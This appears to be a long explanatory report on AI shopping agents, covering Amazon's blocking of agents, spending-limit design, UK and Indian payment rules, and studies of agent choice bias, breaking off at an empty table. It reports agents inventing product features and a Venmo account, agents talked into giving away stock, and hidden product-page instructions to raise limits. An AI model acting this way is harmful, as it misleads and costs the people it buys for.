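Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's agent, in September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and scrapes account data. Amazon adds that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage.

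Amazon also stands to lose advertising revenue, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest detergent has no reason to look at the ads on Amazon's shopping pages. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that prepares retailers for AI agents, told Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". The security complaints may be sound, but better security wouldn't remove the commercial reason for refusing agents.

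If a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, only agents that look like ordinary browsers keep access, so developers have a reason not to identify their agents. Signatures don't solve this unless shops admit at least some of the agents that sign.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

This conflict went to court over Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity whose optional assistant can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

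Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to get around it. In November Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to shop on Amazon while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it first. On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order.

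The ruling depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as where to click. The browser on the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, adds that the Californian claim failed for the same reason.

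Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges replied that the earlier decision was mostly about authorisation and assumed the company was accessing Facebook's servers. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser.

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether an agent that contacts a shop from its developer's servers would be treated differently. This matters for standing spending authority because an agent that reorders coffee while the household's computers are off probably runs on a company's servers. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service.

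On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin reports that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The case is back in the district court, and the August ruling didn't decide whether Perplexity or its users had broken Amazon's terms.

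Contract law could be more awkward for the household. Muse users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If the user is the one accessing the store, as the appeals court held, the user may also be breaking its terms. Amazon could then close the household's account, even if the agent had a valid mandate and a working token and was buying the right product.

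## Setting spending limits

If a shop accepts the household's agent, the spending limits determine how much a fault can cost. The household has set limits of $60 an order and $150 a month. There are other kinds of limit, and each kind restricts the damage from a different failure.

| Limit | A version for the household | Failure it contains | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | $60 | One very large purchase, such as 50 bags of coffee | Any number of $60 orders |
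| Per period | $150 a month | Repeated orders within a month | Another $150 the next month |
| In total | $450, then the household must renew the permission | A fault that nobody notices | Anything until the $450 runs out |
| Number of orders | One pack of detergent every 30 days | Duplicate orders, even cheap ones | One overpriced pack |
| By merchant | Two named shops | Payments to an unfamiliar or fraudulent shop | Bad purchases at the two shops |
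| By category | Groceries and household goods | A flight or a games console | The wrong groceries |

The household needs more than one of these limits. With only the $60 limit per order, an agent that placed one order a day could spend $21,900 a year. With only the monthly limit, the agent could spend $150 on a single bag of coffee.

### How much a fault can cost

Suppose a fault makes the agent reorder coffee as often as its limits allow. The fault begins on 31 March, before the agent has bought anything that month, and the household notices on 4 May, the fault's 35th day.

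| Rule | When the agent can spend | Most it can spend |
|---|---|---|
| $150 each calendar month | $150 on 31 March, $150 in April, $150 in early May | $450 |
| $150 in any 30 days | $150 on 31 March, $150 on 30 April | $300 |
| $150 in total | $150 on 31 March | $150 |

The calendar limit permits $450 because the fault falls in three calendar months, even though it covers only one day of March and four days of May. Each time the agent tries to pay, a rolling limit counts everything spent in the previous 30 days, so money spent on 31 March counts until 30 April, while a single limit on total spending never resets.

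In general, the maximum loss depends on the limit, the reset rule and the delay before somebody discovers the fault and stops it:

- For calendar periods, multiply the limit by the number of periods the fault touches.
- For a rolling limit, divide the length of the fault by the length of the window, round up, and multiply by the limit. Here 35 ÷ 30 rounds up to 2.
- For a single total, the maximum is the total itself.

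Noticing earlier lowers the maximum the agent can spend only if it happens before a reset. If the household had noticed on 1 May instead of 4 May, the agent could already have spent the full $450. Noticing on 29 April would have reduced the maximum to $300 under the calendar limit and $150 under the rolling one.

Calendar limits are weakest at the end of a month, when an agent with a $150 monthly limit could spend $150 just before midnight and another $150 just after. The limit caps spending at $1,800 over any 12 consecutive whole calendar months, but a year that starts mid-month includes parts of 13 months, so the agent could spend $1,950.

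Adding a limit over a shorter period reduces the loss from faults that somebody catches early. If the agent could also spend no more than $60 in any seven days, a fault the household noticed within a week would cost at most $60 instead of $150.

### Enforcing the limit outside the language model

All these figures apply only if something enforces the limit. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the language model has to keep track of it, add up past orders correctly and ignore any text that contradicts it. The models that Shimizu and colleagues tested mostly stayed within a limit on a single purchase, but staying within a monthly limit also requires a record of earlier purchases, which a model may not have in a new conversation.

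As with approval steps, the spending limit is safer when enforced by separate software that can block a payment regardless of the model's output. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* relies on such checks to keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded".

The software also needs one running total for everything the agent buys. Suppose the agent can pay with a card, a digital wallet and a shop balance that tops itself up, each with its own limit of $150 a month. The agent can then spend $450 a month, and the fault that began on 31 March could cost $1,350 even if each provider enforced its limit correctly. Separate limits at each shop have the same weakness.

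The household could avoid this by giving the agent a single virtual card or a dedicated bank account. Otherwise, a service has to approve every payment before any provider releases the money, and the agent must be unable to bypass that service.

### Keeping the running total right

Even a single running total can fail if the software checks two orders at once. Suppose the agent has spent $100 this month and sends two $40 orders at the same moment. The software checks each order against the $100, finds that $140 is within the limit, and approves both, which brings the total to $180 and puts it over the limit. To prevent this, the software has to handle one order at a time and reserve the first $40 before it checks the second.

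Pending payments cause a similar error, because shops often take the money only when the goods ship. If the software counts only completed charges, a faulty agent could place ten $60 orders in an afternoon before the total rose above zero. The software should count each order's price on approval and later replace it with the actual charge. If the shop ships a $58 order in two parcels and charges $30 and $28, the order should add $58 to the total, not $116.

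The software can release the reserved money if the shop rejects or cancels the order. If it's unclear whether an order succeeded, the software should keep counting the amount until the outcome is clear. If a charge arrives after its reservation has expired, the software should still count it, even if that takes the total over $150, so that the agent can't spend more.

It's safer to leave refunds out of the calculation, though adding them back seems fair because the household has recovered the money. If refunds were added back, an agent could keep buying and returning things indefinitely, and a $42 refund in April for a bag of coffee ordered in March would raise April's limit to $192. A person can restore the amount when a replacement is needed.

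The software should compare the full amount the shop will charge with the limit. A $57 coffee order passes the $60 limit, but $6 for delivery brings the total to $63, and sales tax of 8% alone would bring it to $61.56. An agent that checks only the price on the product page will miss both charges.

Foreign currencies add uncertainty because the exchange rate may change before the bank completes the charge. At $1.30 to the pound, a £45 order costs $58.50. If the rate rises to $1.34 and the bank adds a 3% fee, the household pays $62.11. The software could reserve a few per cent extra and correct the total afterwards. AP2's per-payment limit avoids conversion by requiring the payment to be in the same currency, so an order in pounds would fail a dollar limit. This is safe but rules out some valid purchases.

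### Variable recurring payments in the UK

Banks in the UK already enforce limits of this kind. With a variable recurring payment (VRP), a customer approves a series of payments once, and the amounts and dates can vary within agreed limits. A licensed payment firm sends each payment request to the customer's bank. Open Banking Limited's technical standard requires the customer to prove their identity to the bank when setting up the permission, but not for each later payment.

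Under Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, the payment firm is responsible for requesting only payments within the limits, and the bank is responsible for refusing any others. A mistake at the payment firm alone therefore shouldn't break a limit.

A permission can include a maximum for each payment and up to six limits on spending over periods ranging from a day to a year. Most periods can follow the calendar or start from the date of the permission. If a period follows the calendar, banks must reduce the first period's limit in proportion to the days left. In Open Banking Limited's example, a £31 monthly limit that starts on 15 October allows £17 in October.

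That rule would help the household only if the fault began on the day the permission took effect. A $150 monthly limit that started on 31 March would allow $4.84 that day, and the worst case by 4 May would fall from $450 to about $305. If the household had granted the permission in January, the agent could still spend the full $450. Starting each month on the date of the permission can also help. If months ran from the 10th to the 9th, the same fault would fall within two periods and cost at most $300. But the limit would still reset all at once, so the agent could spend $150 on the 9th and another $150 on the 10th.

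Under Open Banking Limited's rules, rejected payments don't count towards a limit, and refunds don't restore it. Banks count each permission separately, and customers can grant as many as they like. In the version that needs no further authentication, each permission names a fixed recipient, so a household that used two coffee shops would need two permissions. Giving each a monthly limit of £150 would allow £300 a month in total. The household could keep the total to £150 by allowing £90 at one shop and £60 at the other, but it would have to predict how much it would spend at each.

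A permission may also have no end date, and the bank isn't allowed to cut off access just because no payments have gone through for a while. The customer can see and cancel active permissions in the banking app at any time, according to Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments*. Payments already under way may still go through.

The household couldn't yet rely on a VRP to buy coffee. Banks first offered VRPs for "sweeping", which moves money between a customer's own accounts and excludes online shopping. Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative UK banks and fintechs launch new payment scheme* (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 the UK Payments Initiative, an industry company, launched a scheme for paying businesses. Its first stage covers regulated financial services, utilities, rail, government and charities. Payment Expert (2026) reports that these sectors came first because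 of their low fraud risk and existing consumer protections, and that e-commerce was left to a second stage.

Online shops also need a workable business model for these payments. UK Finance, the banking trade body, proposed one in January in its *Industry Proposal for a Commercial Model for Wave 2 cVRP* (2026). Banks may not want the scheme to succeed, since it competes with card payments, on which they earn fees. But VRPs already make up about 16% of open banking payments, according to figures from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, cited in Lewis Silkin's *UK Payments Initiative launches new open banking recurring payments scheme* (2026).

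### Advance notice and extra checks in India

India's central bank also tries to shorten the delay before customers discover a problem. Its rules on e-mandates (standing permissions for recurring payments) apply to cards, prepaid accounts and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's instant payment network. The current version, the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), took effect on 21 April.

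The customer has to pass an additional authentication check to register an e-mandate and to make the first payment. At least 24 hours before each later payment, the issuer must send a notice with the merchant's name, the amount, the time and the reason. The customer can then refuse that payment or cancel the whole e-mandate. Automatic top-ups for road tolls and public transport cards are exempt from the notice.

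A payment of up to ₹15,000, about $158, needs no further authentication. For insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills, the limit is ₹100,000. Above these limits, the customer must authenticate again before the payment can go ahead. If the payment amount varies, the issuer must also let the customer set a maximum per payment.

If the household read every notice, it could stop a duplicate coffee order before losing any money. But the notice doesn't have to list the goods, so a $42 payment for the wrong coffee would look the same as one for the right coffee. Waiting 24 hours could also make an agent miss a sale that ends sooner.

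The e-mandate rules don't set a maximum monthly total or number of payments. They also exempt e-mandates from "any other limits / controls set by the customer". Presumably this prevents a general card limit from blocking an insurance premium, but it also prevents a customer from using such a limit to cap several e-mandates together.

Notices haven't prevented every problem. In February 2026 the Reserve Bank asked the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, to examine a rise in complaints about incorrect automatic payments and difficulty cancelling them, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026). Customers were probably already receiving notices by then, because the April rules mostly consolidate older ones.

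### Delegating payments through UPI

A newer feature, UPI Circle, comes closer to what the household wants. It lets an account holder share payment access with a second user. With full delegation, the second user can complete payments alone, up to ₹5,000 (about $53) each and ₹15,000 (about $158) a month, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). These caps are close to the household's own limits. With partial delegation, the account holder has to complete each payment with a PIN.

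In October 2025 NPCI allowed connected devices and software to act as the second user. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) describes this as a foundation for payments by AI agents.

The ₹15,000 monthly limit applies to each delegation, and an account holder can have five, so five agents could spend ₹75,000 a month between them. NPCI's payment app, BHIM, allows full delegation for up to five years, as Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity* reports. Over five years, one delegation at that limit could total ₹900,000, or about $9,500. A household that chose a small monthly limit may not realise how much it has permitted altogether.

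Another feature, Reserve Pay, works more like a limit on total spending. The customer sets aside money in the account, and a business can take several payments from that amount. Many banks cap it at ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, according to PaymentsJournal. A fault lasting 35 days could use up the ₹10,000 but couldn't draw more from the account through that reservation.

*India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reported that NPCI planned to combine these features in a Unified Agent Protocol, which would let agents make small purchases, such as groceries, without individual approval. On 11 September, however, *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that NPCI had paused the protocol to work on user protection and on who would be liable when agents go wrong. NPCI already had the payment limits for the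 protocol, so the pause suggests that it didn't think they were enough.

### What every limit lets through

A spending limit doesn't block a bad purchase that costs less than the limit. An agent can still buy the wrong detergent, or pay $30 for a bottle that costs $18 elsewhere. If it bought that bottle every month, the household would lose $144 a year, and lowering the monthly limit from $150 to $100 wouldn't help.

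The agent can also split a purchase that is over the limit for a single order. To buy $110 worth of coffee, it can place a $55 order at each of two shops. A limit on the number of orders would catch this only if it counted orders from both shops together.

Bad purchases can also prevent good ones. If the agent spends $150 on unwanted coffee on the first of the month, it can't buy detergent until the limit resets. The refused order would at least warn the household if the wallet reported it. An alert at $120 would come earlier. In the example above, the agent could reach $120 on 31 March, and a household that acted at once could avoid most of the $450 loss.

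### How tight to make the limits

A lower limit reduces the worst-case loss but blocks more of the orders the household wants. If the household normally spends $120 a month, the $150 limit leaves room for prices to rise by 25%. If they rise by 35%, as the Hermans' coffee did between two orders in 2024, the usual shopping costs $162 and the last order fails.

Tight limits can also make the household pay more per unit. A 100-wash box of detergent at $64 exceeds the $60 limit, so the agent might buy a 40-wash box for $32 instead. The household would then pay 80 cents a wash rather than 64, which is 25% more.

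The wallet could ask for approval instead of refusing such orders, as the Indian rules require above ₹15,000. But if the limit is close to normal spending, the requests will come often, and the household may start approving them without reading them. The household may also raise the limit to $500 to stop the interruptions, which would leave it less protected than it would have been with a $200 limit.

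Using two thresholds makes more sense. The first should be a little above normal spending and trigger a request for approval. The second should be the most the household is willing to lose, and the wallet should block anything beyond it until somebody changes the limit. For this household, the wallet could require approval for any purchase that would bring spending over 30 days above $150, and block any that would bring it above $200. A cumulative limit of $450 would force a review after about four months of normal shopping, even if nobody had noticed a problem.

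The 30-day window would sometimes cause an unnecessary request, since two monthly orders can fall fewer than 30 days apart in February. That is a small inconvenience compared with letting the agent spend two months' money in one night. Only a person should be able to raise either threshold, through the wallet or banking app. If the agent could raise them, an attacker could hide an instruction on a product page to raise the limit first and then buy the coffee.

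## Testing how the agent chooses when nobody is attacking it

A spending limit caps how much a bad choice can cost, but it doesn't help the agent choose better. Language models misread requests and product pages even when every seller is honest, so the agent may still buy the household the wrong detergent. Operator's unrequested purchase of eggs is a striking example, but most such mistakes are less obvious.

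### Ordinary mistakes in the basket

Researchers usually study these mistakes in simulated shops, where they know what the agent should have bought. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 62 failed runs in one such shop, WebShop. In half of them, the agent found roughly the right product but chose the wrong size, colour or quantity. In another 15%, it bought from the wrong category. The household would notice if dishwasher tablets arrived instead of its usual detergent, but it might not notice a bottle of that detergent that holds a third less.

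Agents also invent product details. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examines 69 failed runs by GPT-5. A language model sorted the failures, so the shares are approximate. In 27 runs (39%), the agent claimed a feature it hadn't confirmed on the product page, such as "pet-safe", usually because the title seemed to imply it. In nine more, it returned several products when the task called for one.

The agent can misread the request by filling in what the user left out. *CARTBench* (November 2026), a test of shopping advice, found that every model it covered sometimes treated unknown preferences or possessions as known. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 tended to recommend a purchase before asking the simulated shopper enough questions.

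Agents can also get prices wrong. *AgenticShop* (2026) reports model outputs that described a product as within budget when its actual price was above the range. An outdated price can cause the same error. If a search result still shows coffee at $42 after the shop has raised it to $49, the agent may pass over a rival's $45 bag and pay $4 more than it needed to.

Return conditions are easy to miss because they often appear on a separate page and don't change the total price. An agent comparing a $40 bag with a $42 one may choose the cheaper bag without noticing that its seller accepts no returns. Shimizu and colleagues found with final-sale clothes that noticing the condition doesn't always prevent a bad choice.

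Error rates in these tests can be very high. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight agents, built on models that anyone can download, on 100 shopping tasks each. The final basket was exactly right in 30% to 57% of runs. When a request needed clarifying, the agents failed to ask in 3% to 34% of cases. The agent built on Qwen3.5-35B achieved the shopping goal most often, in 66% of runs, but its basket was exactly right in only 49%, apparently because it bought too much.

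These were small models on deliberately difficult tasks. A strong model reordering a known bottle of detergent should do far better. But the gap between 66% and 49% matters for test design, because an agent that also added fabric softener will pass a test that only checks whether the detergent is in the basket.

### A mock store with shuffled shelves

An agent can also buy an acceptable product for a bad reason, such as its position on the page, which can't be detected from a single order. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock store called ACES to measure this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, first released in August 2025.

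The store shows eight products in two rows of four. The products come from Amazon and cover eight categories, including toilet paper, toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent searches, receives a screenshot of the page and picks one product. It can't scroll, read reviews or look at the page again, so the experiment tests how it chooses separately from how well it navigates a website.

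Some tests had a correct answer. When the instructions specified a budget, colour or brand, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always complied, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of runs. In another test, the models chose among eight identical products, one of which was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one 64% of the time, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, failed only 0.5% of the time. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Some models identified the best offer but rejected it, citing a preference for the "standard" price.

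In the main experiment, the researchers shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels at random. On a real site, a product labelled "Overall Pick" may simply be better than its rivals. Random labels remove that explanation, so any extra sales must come from the label itself. With nearly 4,000 choices from each of three models, the researchers estimated a score for every product:

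score = position effect + label effects + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The agent's chance of picking a product is proportional to *e* raised to the product's score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds by *e*^1.06, or about 2.9. This raises a 10% chance of being picked (odds of 0.111) to 24.3% (odds of 0.321). The label raises the same 10% chance to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

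A "sponsored" label had the opposite effect, lowering the 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Advertising may still work on agents, because sponsored products on real sites also get better positions, and all three models favoured the top row. According to Columbia Business School's account of the study, GPT-4.1 favoured products on the left, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

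All three models preferred cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, as most people would. They differed in how much more they would pay for each advantage. The table shows how much a seller with each advantage could raise the price and still keep the same share of sales.

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of second row | About 100% | About 100% | About 17% |
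| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | About a third | 67% | About a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

By these figures, Claude Sonnet 4 would buy a bottle of detergent as often at $38.40 with the "Overall Pick" label as at $20 without it. The order at $38.40 would pass every limit the household has set.

Trusting the label may be reasonable. A hurried person might do the same, and the study has no human shoppers for comparison. Choosing by position is harder to defend, since position carried no information in this store. Telling the models to ignore it barely helped. When the researchers also told them to prioritise price, the models became more sensitive to price and relied less on the label, but some position bias remained. It also remained when the models received the products as a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so an agent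 that reads a shop's catalogue directly can have the same bias.

### A seller rewrites its description

Besbes and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by adapting to these agents. They ran each category 200 times with shuffled positions to find every product's share of sales, then picked one product at random from those that had sold at all. They gave a second AI model, acting for the seller, the page, the product's features and its rivals' shares. It could rewrite the product's description but couldn't invent features. They then repeated the 200 runs with the same shuffles.

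The new wording raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. It made no statistically reliable difference in three quarters of the combinations of product category and model, but some of the gains in the rest were large. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, and one brand of toilet paper gained 15.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.

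The household's agent could switch brands between January and February merely because a seller had rewritten a product description, even if the new description was honest and the goods and the price stayed the same. A good description may help a human shopper too. Dishonest listings are a separate problem, which the simulated market Magentic Marketplace has tested with injected instructions.

### What has changed with newer models

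The numbers above come from models of early and mid-2025. Besbes and colleagues have since extended the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. These newer models also favoured platform endorsements, low prices and good ratings, and were less likely to choose sponsored products. They did better on the simple tests with one correct answer. A product's position still strongly affected their choices, but the effect varied between providers and versions, and an update could drastically change which products an agent bought.

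Two studies from 2026 suggest that a product's position may matter less than the first ACES results imply, at least for some agents. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people do and were less deterred by a low ranking, although they tended to skip the middle of the list. Position affected the final choice mainly when the model was set to low reasoning effort. Every model that neglected the middle did so less at higher effort. A company that lowers the effort setting to save money could therefore make its agent a worse shopper without changing the model.

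*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how large a price difference is needed to outweigh the advantage of being listed first. When prices were equal, every model tested almost always chose the first product. A difference of at most 3.2% was enough to outweigh that advantage for the price-sensitive models, compared with 14% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two weak models, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. On a $20 bottle, the price-sensitive models could waste up to 64 cents, and the two weak models more than $16. The bias became nearly absolute when the agents worked from images, which may partly explain why ACES, which used screenshots, found such large effects.

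There is less evidence on the best models of late 2026. In September, the AI newsletter Latent Space asked frontier models to recommend software tools in 161 categories. In 28 categories, every model clearly favoured the same tool. A similar pattern in household goods could send many families' orders to one product. The models also tended to favour their own makers' coding tools. The test covered software recommendations rather than household purchases, but a household might reasonably check whether an agent made by a retailer favours that retailer's own brand.

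### A shopper described in words

ACES gave its agents generic requests. Real users often describe themselves instead and may never mention a number. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) examines what a seller can learn from an agent that has only such a description.

In their experiment, one AI agent bought wireless headphones from another over up to four exchanges. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer had a description of a consumer and no budget. The researchers wrote six descriptions and assigned each a maximum price between $50 and $500, which the buyer never saw. In the other half, the buyer had one of those six maximum prices as its budget, instructions to keep it secret, and no description. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

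| Consumer in the description | Assigned maximum | Average estimate | Average estimate after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student on a very tight budget | $50 | $88 | $142 |
| Recent graduate in a first job | $100 | $104 | $130 |
| Young marketing professional | $150 | $163 | $171 |
| Consultant who travels often | $200 | $260 | $215 |
| Music enthusiast with a comfortable career | $300 | $377 | $236 |
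| Serious audiophile | $500 | $510 | $520 |

With the original descriptions, each extra $100 in the assigned maximum raised the estimate by about $100. With a secret budget, it raised the estimate by only $21. The average error was $48 with a description and $92 with a budget.

The original descriptions contained phrases such as "every dollar matters", which might have revealed the buyer's finances. So the researchers wrote new descriptions of similar people without financial language. The last column shows the results: an extra $100 still raised the estimate by $85. When they instead removed every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the original conversations, the figure was $93. Most of the information seems to come from how the agent shops, such as which features it asks about and whether it hesitates over a $40 difference.

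The experiment has limits. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part, and it may be unusually good at recognising its own habits. The researchers invented the customers and guessed their maximum prices, so the estimates show that a seller could recognise the type of customer, not what an actual student would pay. The seller could discount its fixed prices by up to 10%, and never used the estimates to charge more. The researchers also didn't test a buyer with both a description and a budget, which is probably the most common case.

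Even so, the result counts against vague instructions. "Get us decent coffee, we both work from home and we're fussy about it" gives the wallet no figure to enforce, and it may help a seller that negotiates or personalises prices. In one published conversation, the agent for the student on a very tight budget spent much of its time considering headphones that cost $40 more. A human friend might have done that too, but "tight" doesn't set a specific limit, such as $50.

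Alavi and Nozari argue that a privacy instruction can't fix this, because the agent reveals the information by doing its job well. They suggest placing an intermediary between buyer and seller, rotating the descriptions or pooling many consumers' requests, all of which make the service less personal. For repeat orders, it is easier for the household to withhold personal information from the agent, which doesn't need it to reorder a listed detergent.

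### Claude runs a small shop

These experiments last minutes, but an agent with standing spending authority can spend money for months. Project Vend, run by Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives some idea of how an agent handles money over a longer period. In the first phase, in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

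In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes part of the instructions given to Claudius. It had to make a profit, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and shouldn't order much more than about 30 of each product.

Claudius lost money. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures* lists repeated pricing errors, tungsten cubes ordered at a loss and a Venmo account that Claudius had made up. On 1 April, Claudius insisted it could deliver goods in person wearing a blazer, and sent alarmed messages to security. Employees provoked some of the losses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that they talked Claudius into selling the cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

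In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it software for tracking customers and stock. Another agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The business was still modest. *Project Vend*, a summary of the second phase on the market-news site AllMind, lists $2,649.20 at one point towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

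Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better records. Claudius also remained too accommodating, and The Decoder reports that it kept making legal errors and being manipulated by customers. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco street with an AI manager and a $100,000 starting budget.

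Some of this applies to a household's shopping agent. An agent that invents a payment account could also invent a delivery address, and the records that helped Claudius resemble the record of past orders that a shopping agent needs. But most of Claudius's worst decisions were about selling, where it had to set prices and resist many customers who enjoyed teasing it. The household's agent sets no prices and serves only one family.

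A shop also has accounts that track how well it is doing. If Claudius sold cubes too cheaply, they showed a loss. A household has no profit figure and may never see the cheaper offer, so its agent can buy the $30 bottle of detergent instead of the $18 one without any loss showing up. Project Vend therefore can't show how often an agent picks the wrong detergent, which has to be tested directly.

### A test for the household's agent

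A useful test needs a copy of a shop's listings, because nobody outside the shop can rearrange its real pages. The agent should stop at the finished basket, so that mistakes cost nothing. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Write 12 fixed requests and keep them unchanged. Most should be ordinary reorders of detergent and coffee. A few should contain a trap, such as a smaller bottle at the usual price, a final sale, a delivery charge that takes the total over $60, or a request for "tablets" that the agent ought to query.
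2. Write down the acceptable answers before running anything. *EComAgentBench* (2026) counts a run as correct if the agent finds the intended product or another that meets every requirement. When its researchers checked 17 runs in which GPT-5.4 had chosen a different product, all 17 turned out to be valid alternatives.
3. Show eight products for each request, and run it eight times in different orders, so that every product appears once in every position. That makes 96 runs.
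4. Check the whole basket, including the size, quantity, final total, return terms and anything extra.
5. Repeat the test after every change to the model, its instructions or its reasoning setting.

Bias needs a separate test, because an agent can make a biased choice and still buy an acceptable product. The tester can list the same detergent at $18 and $20, put an "Overall Pick" label on the $20 listing, and then move the label to the $18 one. An agent that follows the label costs the household an extra $2 a bottle whenever the label is on the $20 listing.

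The number of runs matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose the agent gets 5% of orders wrong, which at three orders a month means nearly two bad orders a year. The chance that *n* independent runs show no error at all is 0.95^*n*. After 20 runs it is still 36%, so a clean result proves little. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the tester needs

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

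or 59 runs. The 96 runs leave some room. If they produce no more than one error, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

That holds for the average over this mix of requests, not for each one. If the agent got the coffee request wrong 5% of the time, eight runs of it would still all be clean 66% of the time. The runs also have to be reasonably independent. Repeating one request 59 times with the products in the same order may only produce the same answer each time.

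Comparing an agent before and after an update takes even more runs. The tester would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. With 96 runs of each, the tester would probably detect a rise to 20% but could easily miss a rise to 10%.

Households won't run these tests for purchases like detergent, but the agent's maker or a consumer organisation could. The consumer organisation would have less reason to choose test baskets that are easy for the agent. A household can ask which version the maker tested, and go back to approving each order when the model changes.

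## Product listings written to manipulate agents

Nobody caused the errors in those tests on purpose, but a seller who wants the household's order can. The mildest method is to word a truthful listing to suit the agent's model. Less honest sellers can invent claims and reviews, build pages that hurry or trap the shopper, or hide instructions to the agent in a product's description.

### Wording that suits the model

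*A Cue's Hidden Price* measured the value of ordinary sales talk as well as the value of being listed first. The researchers showed a model two matched pairs of headphones, added one sentence of sales talk to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is how much extra the sentence lets the seller charge.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
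|---|---|---|---|
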